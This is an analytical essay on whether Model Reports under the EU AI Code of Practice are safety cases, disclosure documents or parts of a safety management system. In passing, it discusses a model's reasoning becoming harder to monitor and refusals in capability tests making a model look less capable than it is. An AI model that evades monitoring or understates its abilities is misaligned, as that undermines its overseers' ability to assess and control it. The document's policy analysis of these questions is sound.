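The drafters kept much of the report's evidence section throughout. Both the first draft and the final chapter ask for the level of risk before and after safeguards. All three versions require providers to revisit the assessment at least every six months while the model is on the market, but the final chapter limits this to a provider's most capable models and adds exceptions. The second draft added the duties to include outside experts' reports and to report technical developments that change the wider risk landscape.

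The final chapter also requires three things that neither of the first two drafts listed among the report's contents: a specification of the model's intended behaviour, random samples from each relevant test and a six-month outlook. These additions make the evidence easier to check, but they do not restore the AI Office's early access to the report.

The lighter rules for models that resemble safe ones changed more than once. In the second draft, a provider could test a model in less depth if most AI safety researchers would expect its risk profile to be very similar to an existing model's, and could ask the AI Office if in doubt. The third draft referred to "safe originator models", and the final chapter refers to "safe reference models", with the conditions described earlier. Under the final rules, the provider makes the comparison itself, without the second draft's test of what outside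 researchers would expect.

The list of risks that every report must address also got shorter. The first draft had six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft treated automated AI research as part of losing human oversight, which left five. The final chapter dropped large-scale discrimination, leaving four. A provider must still consider risks to fundamental rights when it looks for other risks, but it no longer always has to justify why the risk of large-scale discrimination is acceptable.

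Some civil-society groups had wanted the opposite. In its submission on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over present risks to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). This dispute was over which harms a provider should have to answer for, and it would have arisen whether the document was called a report or a safety case.

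### Reasons for the choice of words

In the second draft, the drafters explained their choices about the new name, the deadline, publication and the link to internal decisions. They did not discuss the term "safety case", but the first draft had not used it, so there was no change to explain. Any account of why they preferred "report" is therefore an inference from the reasons they gave for other choices. They also warned readers not to infer much from what stayed the same between drafts, since they might not have got to it yet.

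The drafters' wish to keep methods flexible explains why they would avoid detailed rules for safety cases better than it explains why they would avoid the term. They said repeatedly that they did not want to fix methods that might soon be out of date. They wrote that a fixed list of safeguards could become outdated or even "actively counterproductive", and that requiring outcomes would probably work better. They also wanted to avoid an overly fixed process for risk assessment. These views might well have made them hesitate to prescribe a particular form of argument, but the ministry's definition doesn't prescribe one, as long as the argument is structured. In Measure 5.3, the drafters asked for the substance of a safety case without naming a method.

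In the second draft, the drafters referred to the "nascency" of the science of assessing systemic risks, and providers argued that there were too few qualified external assessors for strict testing mandates. There was no agreed way to write a safety case for a general-purpose model in 2024, so requiring one might have seemed premature. On publication, however, the drafters argued that outside researchers needed to see more of the evidence because the science was young. The field's immaturity is also a reason to ask for an explicit argument, since a test result means little on its own when experts disagree about what it measures.

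An explanation based on the law fits the texts better. Article 56 calls for documentation, and the second draft based the Model Report on Article 55(1) and on Article 53(1)(a), the duty to keep technical documentation. A duty to document leads naturally to a report. None of these articles lets the AI Office approve a model before release, and a voluntary code that spells out the Act's duties could hardly create that power. This largely explains why a Model Report does not need a regulator's acceptance. The law does not rule out calling the report a safety case, because a safety case is also documentation and can exist without that acceptance.

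In the third draft, the drafters cut commitments and removed every numerical target. This simplification may explain why the final chapter has shorter wording than the "chain of reasoning" of December 2024. The drafters did not give this reason in the explanations published with the second draft, but those came before the cuts. Simplification cannot explain why the term "safety case" was missing in November 2024, before any simplification had begun.

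The evidence is strongest for industry pressure, but it concerns the duties and not the name. The drafters attributed three changes at least partly to objections from providers: the later deadline, the limits on external testing, and the easier publication rules. They also dropped the requirement to share the internal document, which they attributed at least partly to objections from "some respondents". Those objections probably came mostly from companies, since they describe a company's internal processes.

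Each of these changes removed something that matters when a regulator uses a safety case. The AI Office could no longer read the report before the decision, or be sure that the company had relied on that same report. Fewer models would need outside testing before release, and the public would see less of the reasoning. But as part of the same compromise, the drafters also strengthened the argument inside the report. Providers accepted, or at least did not prevent, a duty to explain themselves more fully to the regulator.

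The name may have mattered to them too. In rail and defence, people associate safety cases with a regulator's acceptance, and providers feared the Model Report would come to imply that acceptance. Calling it a safety case would have made that fear harder to ease. But the drafters chose "report" before they had received any comments on a draft. They may already have known of the concern, because they had held a workshop with providers and received nearly 430 submissions to an earlier consultation. The drafts do not show that any provider objected to the term "safety case", or that anyone on the drafting side proposed it.

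## The view that the reports are safety cases under another name

A provider has to argue that its model's risks are acceptable, and it may not go ahead unless they are. On one view, this already makes the Model Report a safety case, whatever the drafters called it. Nobody appears to have defended this view in full in print, but several authors have made parts of the case for it, and the text of the Code supports further steps in the argument.

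### Support in the literature

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) come closest to this view in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter. In discussing how companies justify releasing a model, she and her co-authors mention the Code's requirement to give reasons for proceeding, then turn to safety cases as a proposed way of showing that a system is safe enough to release. They treat the two as answers to the same problem but do not say that a Model Report is a safety case.

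They also doubt whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed the method for mature systems, and it is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety. This is a reason to be wary of the method, but it does little to distinguish safety cases from Model Reports, because the justification in a Model Report has the same weakness. If criminals find a use for Larkfield's model that none of the company's 40 hacking tasks covers, its argument fails whether the document is called a safety case or a Model Report.

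The definitions that AI researchers use are easier to satisfy than the Ministry of Defence's. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes two of them, from papers that much later work on AI safety cases draws on. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as a "structured rationale" that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence and a structured argument that the system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". A Model Report with a well-organised justification would probably meet both definitions. The ministry also requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and the Code has no equivalent requirement.

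Calling a document a safety case does not guarantee that it contains a safety argument either. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template from the AI safety-case literature in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. On that point, the template contains less reasoning than Measure 7.2 of the Code requires.

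### What the text of the Code supports

The view is strongest on the link between a report's argument and the decision to deploy the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, describes the purpose of the Code's risk assessment as determining whether the risk is acceptable, so that the provider may deploy the model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) gives a similar account and adds that providers must define their criteria for acceptable risk beforehand.

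However, the managers need not have based their decision on the report. A provider that gave the AI Office better reasons than its real ones would breach its duty to describe how it decided, but the Office would have trouble detecting the breach.

The rules on updates also fit a safety case better than a record of tests. A Model Report needs an update when its justification no longer holds, whereas a record of tests goes out of date when somebody runs new ones. Measure 3.5 also requires providers to monitor their models after release, to find out whether a risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the report needs an update. The six-month updates are an exception, since they fall due even if the justification still holds.

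The rule on late reports also suggests that the reports are safety cases, because it lets a company send its reasons for proceeding first and its test results later. If the AI Office mainly wanted a record of testing, one would expect the opposite order. Nobody seems to have made this argument in print, and the order may have another explanation. A justification is short and test records take time to assemble, so the drafters may have asked for what a company could send quickly.

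The Code's rule of interpretation also supports this view. According to one of its recitals, signatories must read every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which is "particularly important" because AI develops so fast. Suppose Larkfield reported in two paragraphs that its experts had reviewed the model and found the risks acceptable. The AI Office could answer that a "detailed justification" must let a reader judge whether the risks are acceptable, and that Larkfield's paragraphs do not.

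One could also object that a Model Report is too thin to be a safety case, since it is a single document written around the time of release. But the ministry's distinction between a safety case and a Safety Case Report suggests that the report need not contain the whole case. Under Measure 4.1, the provider must explain in its Framework how its acceptance criteria ensure that risks are acceptable. In the Model Report, it applies those criteria to one model. Larkfield would argue in its Framework that 10 hacking tasks out of 40 is the right threshold, and in its Model Report that the new model is safely below it. Neither argument is complete without the other, but the AI Office receives both documents, and a provider may refer in its report to anything it has already sent.

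Measure 10.1 requires providers to keep records beyond these two documents, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, for at least ten years after release. They must also track the key decisions in their risk assessment and be able to justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. On this account, the safety case is the whole collection, and the Model Report serves as the Safety Case Report. This is the most defensible version of the view, although it rests on the text of the Code and not on any statement by the drafters.

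### A report that is a safety case

The EU has already used the word "report" for a document that the British call a safety case. The Offshore Safety Directive (2013/30/EU) requires oil and gas companies to prepare a "report on major hazards" for their offshore installations. The UK, then a member state, implemented most of the Directive's health and safety requirements through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. British law had required safety cases offshore since 1992, and the new regulations kept the term.

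Under the EU's Offshore Safety Directive, "Report on Major Hazards" and "safety case" are two names for one document. LRQA's *Offshore Safety Directive FAQs*, a guide from a certification company, lists the "Report on Major Hazards (Safety Case)" as a single item among the documents operators must prepare. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, describes the Directive as "broadly based" on the British regime. The EU's legislators therefore took over much of a system built on safety cases and called its central document a report. The EU's Seveso rules for chemical sites similarly call for a "safety report".

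According to DNV's *Offshore Safety Directive*, a summary by another certification company, a report on major hazards must contain a risk assessment and an emergency response plan, and the company must prepare it before exploration or production begins. The company must also obtain independent verification of the technical solutions critical to the installation's safety. The British regulations separately list what an operator's safety and environmental management system must address, including who is responsible for what and how the operator identifies major hazards and evaluates their likelihood and consequences.

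British offshore law defines a safety case as a document containing specified information about how the operator manages health and safety and controls major accident hazards. That definition does not mention a structured argument. Commitment 7 of the Code also defines the Model Report by its contents, but these expressly include a justification, so on this point the Model Report is closer to the ministry's definition than the offshore definition is.

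The most distinctive feature of the offshore safety case is that the regulator must accept it. For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State decide jointly, and a safety case becomes the "current" one for an installation only once they have accepted it. Later revisions may also need acceptance, depending on what changes, and HSE's *Safety cases* page links to guidance on which changes are material.

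| | Report on major hazards | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An offshore installation | A general-purpose AI model |
| Deadline | Before exploration or production begins | By release, though most of it can follow up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Standard of acceptable risk | In the UK, ALARP | The provider's own criteria |
| Outside checks | Independent verification of safety-critical technology | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
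| Regulator's decision | The regulator must accept the report | None needed before release |
| Revisions | In the UK, some need acceptance before they take effect | The provider sends the update within five business days of confirming it |

The precedent shows that a European document called a "report" can be a safety case. It does not show that the Model Report is one, because EU law also uses that name for many documents that contain no argument about safety. The Code does not cite the Directive, so there is no sign that its drafters had it in mind.

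A better reason to take the parallel seriously is that both regimes set goals. Under a goal-setting regime, the law fixes the result and the company shows how it will achieve it, rather than following a list of rules. LRQA expected this idea to be new to many people in the rest of the EU. Feakins and colleagues see it as the reason for having safety cases, because without a fixed list against which an inspector can check the equipment, the operator has to make the argument for safety. The Code similarly lets a provider choose its own criteria and many of its own methods, and one recital calls for recognition of alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The AI Office would therefore find it hard to judge a provider's choices without an argument that explains them.

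The parallel is weaker for the setting in which each system is used. An offshore operator runs its own platform in one place, so it can say exactly which platform its safety case covers and in what conditions. A general-purpose model goes into products that other companies build, for uses that its developer may never hear about. Under the Code, providers should take account of the software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it, which is sensible but leaves the claim of safety without clear boundaries.

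The obvious objection seems to be that the model reports have no acceptance step. A partial answer is that a document is already a safety case when HSE considers whether to accept it, so a report could be one without being accepted. That is enough to defend the name, but it doesn't address the practical effect of acceptance. An offshore operator must convince a sceptical reader or lose the right to operate, while a signatory has a much weaker reason to write with that reader in mind.

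### Safety over the whole life of a system

The strongest objection concerns the report itself, so pointing to the regulator's powers does not answer it. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project until the system goes out of service, and that a justification written once the system is finished is only part of one. They criticize AI researchers' work on safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment, but the same criticism applies to a report that is due by release.

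They compare a model with an aircraft engine. Manufacturers test engines before use, for example by simulating bird strikes, but an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development. It is not enough that test planes don't crash. Larkfield's justification depends on a low score on hacking tasks after training. A safety engineer would also want to know whether Larkfield considered removing hacking material from the training data, what it saw in checks during training, and what it changed as a result. Without those answers, the low score might be luck, and the next training run might not repeat it.

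The authors warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. They also argue that if AI developers adopt none of the techniques behind safety cases in other industries, the success of those industries is no reason to use safety cases for AI. If so, they would find another phrase for presenting evidence of safety at deployment. They might therefore approve of the Code's drafters calling the document a report.

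Defenders of the view can reply that the Code covers the model's whole life. Providers must test the model at set points during development, such as when training reaches certain amounts of computation, and may continue developing it only if they find its risks acceptable. They must apply safety mitigations throughout the model's life, and the Code's first example is filtering the training data. The Model Report would then be the part of a longer process that the AI Office sees.

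The reply is good on the provider's duties but less convincing on the argument, because the Code does not require anyone to connect the work done during development to the claim of safety at release. The first draft came closer by requiring a report that grew during training, but the drafters dropped that requirement. Under the final text, the report has to describe training methods only at a "high level". The provider must keep track of its key decisions, but it may leave those records scattered across the company until the AI Office asks for them.

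Whether Larkfield's report counts as a safety case in the engineers' sense would therefore depend on the files Larkfield kept. If staff had recorded why they chose the training data and how they responded to each check, the report sent in June could summarise an argument built up over the whole project. But Larkfield could also follow every rule and write its only connected argument in the week before the launch, and the AI Office might not be able to tell from the report alone which it had done.

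## The view that the reports are disclosure documents

If the AI Office cannot tell whether Larkfield's argument guided its work or was written afterwards, the argument may matter less than the information provided with it. On another view, a Model Report is a disclosure document, which gives the regulator a record of what the provider did and found but does not prove anything about whether the model is safe.

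Two commentators have put forward parts of this view. Joel Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing an AI company's first Model Report by documenting its test methods, disclosing the conditions of its adversarial testing and explaining how it assessed systemic risks. His list does not include the justification for releasing the model. He values the reports because they make test results auditable and because regulators in other countries could use them too, which might make following the EU's rules the cheapest way for a company to show that it is trustworthy. This argument for good disclosure would work just as well without Measure 7.2.

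Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, is more critical. She argues that the Code names the stages at which a provider must disclose information but lets the provider decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a provider can comply while disclosing little. She does not claim that the reports prove nothing, though the text of the Code gives that conclusion considerable support.

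### The case from the text

Under Commitment 7, signatories promise to report "information about their model" and about how they assess and reduce its risks. They decide whether those risks are acceptable under a separate commitment, Commitment 4, and use the report to tell the AI Office about that decision. Most of the items in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 are descriptions. The report also includes random samples from each test "to facilitate independent interpretation" of the results. This suggests that the drafters expected readers to draw some of the conclusions themselves, whereas in a safety case the author draws the conclusions and the reader checks the reasoning.

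The Code also doesn't require providers to say which test results (Measure 7.3) support which part of the justification (Measure 7.2). Suppose Larkfield also tested its model on a simulated company network, and the model got much further than the previous one had. Larkfield would have to include that result, but its justification could rest entirely on the low score in the 40 hacking tasks and never mention the simulated network. The report would still have content under every heading, and the AI Office would have to find the conflict itself. The "chain of reasoning" in the second draft would have made the gap easier to see.

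The Code sets a standard for the tests but not for the step from the tests to the conclusion. Appendix 3.1 requires the tests to be accurate on their own terms, informative about the model's behaviour outside the test, and consistent when repeated. Measure 4.2 lets a provider proceed once it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but does not specify whether it should be 60 or 99 per cent sure. The provider also writes the criteria, which is one reason why the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable.

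A provider could therefore complete the report without an argument that would survive a challenge. Larkfield might write that its model scored below the line, that experienced staff chose the safety margin, and that nobody had reported serious misuse of its earlier models. All of this could be true, but the report would not show whether the 40 tasks resemble real attacks, why the staff chose a margin of four, or how Larkfield would have learned of any misuse. The AI Office could object that the justification is not "detailed", but a longer one could have the same weaknesses.

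For some models, the written reasons lead back to an older model that has no written reasons of its own, because a safe reference model released before the Code need never have had a report. The last step in the argument for the newer model is then the date the older one went on the market.

### Choices that look like technical findings

Martino Lena's main objection is that readers may not recognise the choices behind a disclosure. Providers have to decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Better science alone cannot settle these questions, and providers are not required to present their answers as choices. An outsider who mistakes a choice for a technical necessity sees nothing to dispute and nobody to hold responsible if it turns out badly. Martino Lena gives three examples.

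One example comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a test of its abilities, the testers could not tell whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, choosing to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than missing some of them. Martino Lena finds this choice defensible but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical step.

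Such a choice can decide the outcome. Suppose Larkfield's model completed two of the 40 hacking tasks and refused five others. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of two, well below the six at which Larkfield's rule requires special safeguards, while counting them as successes gives seven. The Code partly addresses this problem. Larkfield must report how it scored its tests, and Appendix 3.4 expects testers to have the resources to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. But Larkfield need not explain in the report that another scoring rule was available or that it would have reversed the result.

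Martino Lena's next example comes from the same card, in which OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), and said it would accept no further loss of monitoring. Martino Lena argues that extra evaluators would not resolve this, because they would still be grading against standards set by providers. The Code is stronger here than she allows. It requires the provider to describe the limits of its safeguards, justify the remaining risk, and list the conditions under which the justification would fail. A further loss of monitoring would be an obvious condition to list. A report that merely recorded the loss would arguably not satisfy Measure 7.2.

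Her last example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to the Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. She accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but does not want safety to depend on good faith. Her objection holds, because under Measure 7.4 a company has to explain its choice of evaluator but not why it left a particular one out.

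The two examples from OpenAI are also limited evidence because they come from a system card, which a company writes for the public. A Model Report on the same model might contain reasons that the card leaves out.

### The reasons that the Code does ask for

Martino Lena concedes that the Code requires some justification, including for the criteria by which a provider accepts risks, but says that it leaves providers to decide how much is adequate. The Code requires more justification than this concession suggests, so a document that meets its requirements does more than describe. Besides the overall justification in Measure 7.2, a provider has to justify its description of each systemic risk, any reliance on a reference model, any departure from the Code's listed security measures, and any failure to use an external evaluator.

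The record-keeping duties in Measure 10.1 also cover key decisions and choices of method that need not appear in the report. Larkfield's rule for scoring refusals could well be one of them. However, Larkfield decides which of its decisions were key, and the AI Office has to know enough to ask about them. If Larkfield's testers never thought of the scoring rule as a decision, there may be no record of why they adopted it.

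So Martino Lena is right about many of the smaller choices on which a justification depends, but not about the largest one, because a provider has to tell the AI Office, without being asked, why it considers the risks acceptable. Even reports that only described how providers manage risk would be worth having, since in CSET's view the chapter's minimum standard for that work goes "far beyond current industry practices".

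As a remedy, she would like the next revision of the Code to include a public taxonomy. The AI Office would list the steps at which value judgements are unavoidable, following the Code's own stages from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Providers would then add their decisions to the list, with the principles behind them. They would remain free to decide as they liked, but the Office could compare companies, notice which ones regularly differed from the rest, and challenge their reasons. She thinks the Office could write a first version without waiting for providers, because all three of her examples come from public documents.

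The taxonomy would make missing reasons easier to notice. At present, the AI Office may not realise that a report omits a choice, since nobody has listed the choices it should contain. But Larkfield could give sensible reasons for its scoring rule, its margin and when it stopped testing without showing that together they justify releasing the model. Martino Lena also leaves open what a good justification looks like, because she thinks the technology moves too fast for regulators to set fixed safety standards. Her proposal would mainly improve disclosure, and some of what developers disclosed could be used in a safety case.

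### The Nimrod safety case

Defenders of the safety-case view have a strong reply, which is that documents everyone recognised as safety cases have also been empty paperwork. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod MR2 aircraft, one of which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. They finished it in March 2005, 18 months before the fire.

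Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, he traced the fire partly to design mistakes from 1969, 1979 and 1989. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and their work on the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. The Code comes close to the same assumption when it lets an older model serve as a safe reference partly because it was already on sale.

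The Nimrod safety case failed despite having a recognised name and an independent adviser. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, so he did not blame the method itself. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says that he cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, but that does not fit well with his conclusion.

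Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to call the documents "Risk Cases", to remind the people writing them that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. According to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The ministry's 2024 guidance still calls them safety cases. He evidently thought a title could influence how people did the work, which is a reason to care whether the Code uses the word "report", but he considered the work itself much more important.

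### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic criticism of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls her probably their most prominent critic and puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and they may overlook ways it could fail. Taking more care does not necessarily help, because a careful author can still collect a lot of one-sided evidence. Chris Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

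Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections to safety cases that rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Leveson has also suggested that a safety case can draw the regulator into the same frame of mind as its authors, according to an email in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). The computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied by asking why, in that case, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the authorities do not suffer badly from the same bias. His question fairly challenges how far the problem extends, but it does not show that safety cases avoid it.

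A provider writing a Model Report faces the same temptation, and usually has a launch date to meet, but the disclosure duties help. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and Measure 7.3 requires the provider to hand over all results relevant to understanding the risks, including those it leaves out of its justification. The AI Office would receive the simulated-network result even if Larkfield's staff had persuaded themselves that it did not matter. A reader would be less likely to catch the mistake in a safety case that contained only the evidence its authors thought helpful.

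### A bad safety case or none at all

Some of the faults that proponents of the disclosure view find in the Code are also common criticisms of safety cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists published criticisms that engineers get too little guidance on building effective arguments and that safety cases fail to capture confidence and uncertainty. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The drafters of the Code therefore had no settled standard of proof to borrow.

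The ministry's definition describes a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". It makes more sense to treat these words as the standard a safety case should meet than as conditions for being one. If they were conditions, the Nimrod safety case would not count, though Haddon-Cave called it a safety case while condemning nearly everything about it, and no one could be sure that a document was a safety case until they knew whether its argument was sound.

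A safety case must at least attempt an argument, so a folder of test results with no claim and no reasons is not one. A Model Report that complies with Measure 7.2 meets this minimum because the measure requires a justification. If the justification is weak, the report is a bad safety case in the same sense as the Nimrod one. So, contrary to the disclosure view, weak arguments do not prove that the reports are a different kind of document.

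The view is more plausible as a claim about how people may read the reports. A safety case has to be complete and accurate, as a disclosure does, but it also has to convince someone who doubts it. Larkfield's thin justification could be accurate in every sentence, appear under the right heading, and still convince nobody. If the AI Office only checks that each heading has something under it, the reports will function as disclosure documents, even though the Code asks for more.

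## The view that the Code is a safety management system

On a third view, the Safety and Security chapter mainly regulates how a company manages risk, and the Model Report is one of the records this work produces. Only one of the chapter's ten commitments is mainly about the Model Report. Without that commitment, signatories would still have to test their models, set limits on risk, put people in charge of keeping to those limits, and tell the AI Office when something went wrong.

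Engineers use the term "safety management system" for the standing policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation controls risk. The Code's commitments do not use the term, but they include most of these elements. The view also changes what counts as a failure. Suppose Larkfield files an excellent Model Report although its risk committee has not met for a year and its staff skipped half the tests planned for the training period. The safety argument for that model could still be sound, but anyone judging Larkfield's management would say the company had been lucky and would trust its next release less.

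### The Framework

The centre of the system is the Safety and Security Framework that Commitment 1 requires. In the final text by Samwald and colleagues, a Framework has to contain:

- an outline of the provider's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk;
- the acceptance criteria, with a justification for them;
- an outline of the safeguards a model would need on reaching each systemic risk tier, a measurable level defined at least by what the model can do;
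- the points in a model's life at which the provider will run quick extra tests, and why it chose them;
- estimates of when the provider expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- the division of responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
- whether outsiders such as governments influence decisions to go ahead, and by what process;
- the procedure for updating the Framework.

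The quick tests can be automatic and need not meet the standard for full evaluations. Larkfield might rerun its 40 hacking tasks each time the total computation used in training doubles. If the score rose from one to five between two of these tests, the company would have to consider assessing the model more thoroughly, months before any report was due.

The estimates can be date ranges or probabilities, and providers may draw on forecasts made jointly with their competitors. Larkfield might write that it sees an even chance of passing its ten-task line by the middle of 2028, and explain its assumptions. A safety case for one system would have no reason to include such a forecast, because it concerns a model that does not exist yet, but a regulator judging whether a company is planning ahead would want it.

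A provider must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release and then give the AI Office access within five business days, so the Office should have the Framework about a week before the provider's first release. The Model Report may arrive on the day of release. The Office's copy of the Framework must be unredacted, with no exception for national security law like the one that applies to Model Reports.

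After that, the provider must keep the Framework up to date. It has to assess the Framework every 12 months after a release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. In the assessment, the provider considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, as it develops and sells them now and as it expects to over the next 12 months. It also lists every departure from the Framework since the last assessment, explains them, and plans how to avoid more.

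The second part would be the best evidence of whether the system works, but the provider does not have to send it to anyone. The AI Office receives the Framework and each update to it, with a log of what changed and why. If Larkfield found that its staff had skipped tests but saw no need to change the Framework, the Office would learn of this only by asking. This is a difficulty for the view that the Code regulates management, because a regulator would learn more about Larkfield from a list of the rules it broke than from the rules themselves.

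### Who answers for the risk

The Framework must also describe how the company has allocated four responsibilities under Commitment 8. The Code allows for different company structures, but a company is presumed to have complied if it adopts roughly the following arrangement.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it in the Code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
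| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking on it, including through risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

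The people whose work creates the risk have to manage it, so a head of research can't treat safety as another department's problem. Because these people also want to launch the product, the Code adds an executive with no stake in research or sales and an auditor who reports to the board. At Larkfield, the head of research would manage the risk of cyber offence, the chief risk officer would check how the research team scored the hacking tasks, and the head of audit would tell the board whether the tests had taken place. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement, such as giving one board member the oversight role.

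A Model Report does not have to name the person who decided to release the model, but the AI Office can find in the provider's Framework who was responsible for managing the risk. However, Latham & Watkins warned in *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures could conflict with how companies already divide responsibility.

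Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must ensure that these people get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture". Its example indicators include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a ban on retaliating against anyone who takes well-founded concerns to the authorities. This measure covers the Larkfield tester who thought the hacking tasks were too easy. Larkfield can leave her objection out of the Model Report, but it should not punish her for making it or for telling the AI Office. The indicators are only examples, however, and the provider judges its own culture.

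The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU's Publications Office issued on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. Its legal interpretation draws on the commitment's wording and purpose, the surrounding law, and general principles of EU law such as proportionality. It also notes how the three measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, and it ends with practical priorities and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The comparison with other industries comes closest to official support for the third view, although it covers one commitment and not the whole chapter. Signatories have to interpret the Code in line with AI Office guidance, but it is unclear whether a study of this kind counts as guidance.

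### Incidents

A management system also needs a process for learning from failures. Under Commitment 9, providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first report is due within two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

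Each period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that looks less carefully gets more time. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring providers to review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and companies that build on the model to report problems. According to one of its recitals, the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost before anyone knows of an incident. Providers therefore need procedures for recording it beforehand. Larkfield could not reconstruct in September how criminals got round its filter if it had deleted the relevant logs in August.

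The provider must analyse the root cause of a serious incident, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It must also report patterns from its monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A serious incident or near miss is grounds for updating the Model Report, but it is grounds for reassessing the Framework only if it is likely to show that the risks of at least one of the provider's models are unacceptable.

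Larkfield's breach shows why the Framework and the Model Report need separate treatment. If only one model used the faulty filter, an update to its Model Report might be enough. If the Framework had named that kind of filter as the safeguard for every model above the ten-task line, Larkfield would have to ask whether that rule was wrong. This process starts with incident reporting, where Latham & Watkins noted a weakness: the Code does not settle the criteria for which incidents providers must report.

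The AI Office's early conduct fits this view fairly well. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office's first formal requests for information on safety, in August 2026, concerned security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Companies do these things continuously, and a report written for a launch captures them only in part. By November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This doesn't prove that the Office sees the Code as a management system, since it would also need such information to check a safety case.

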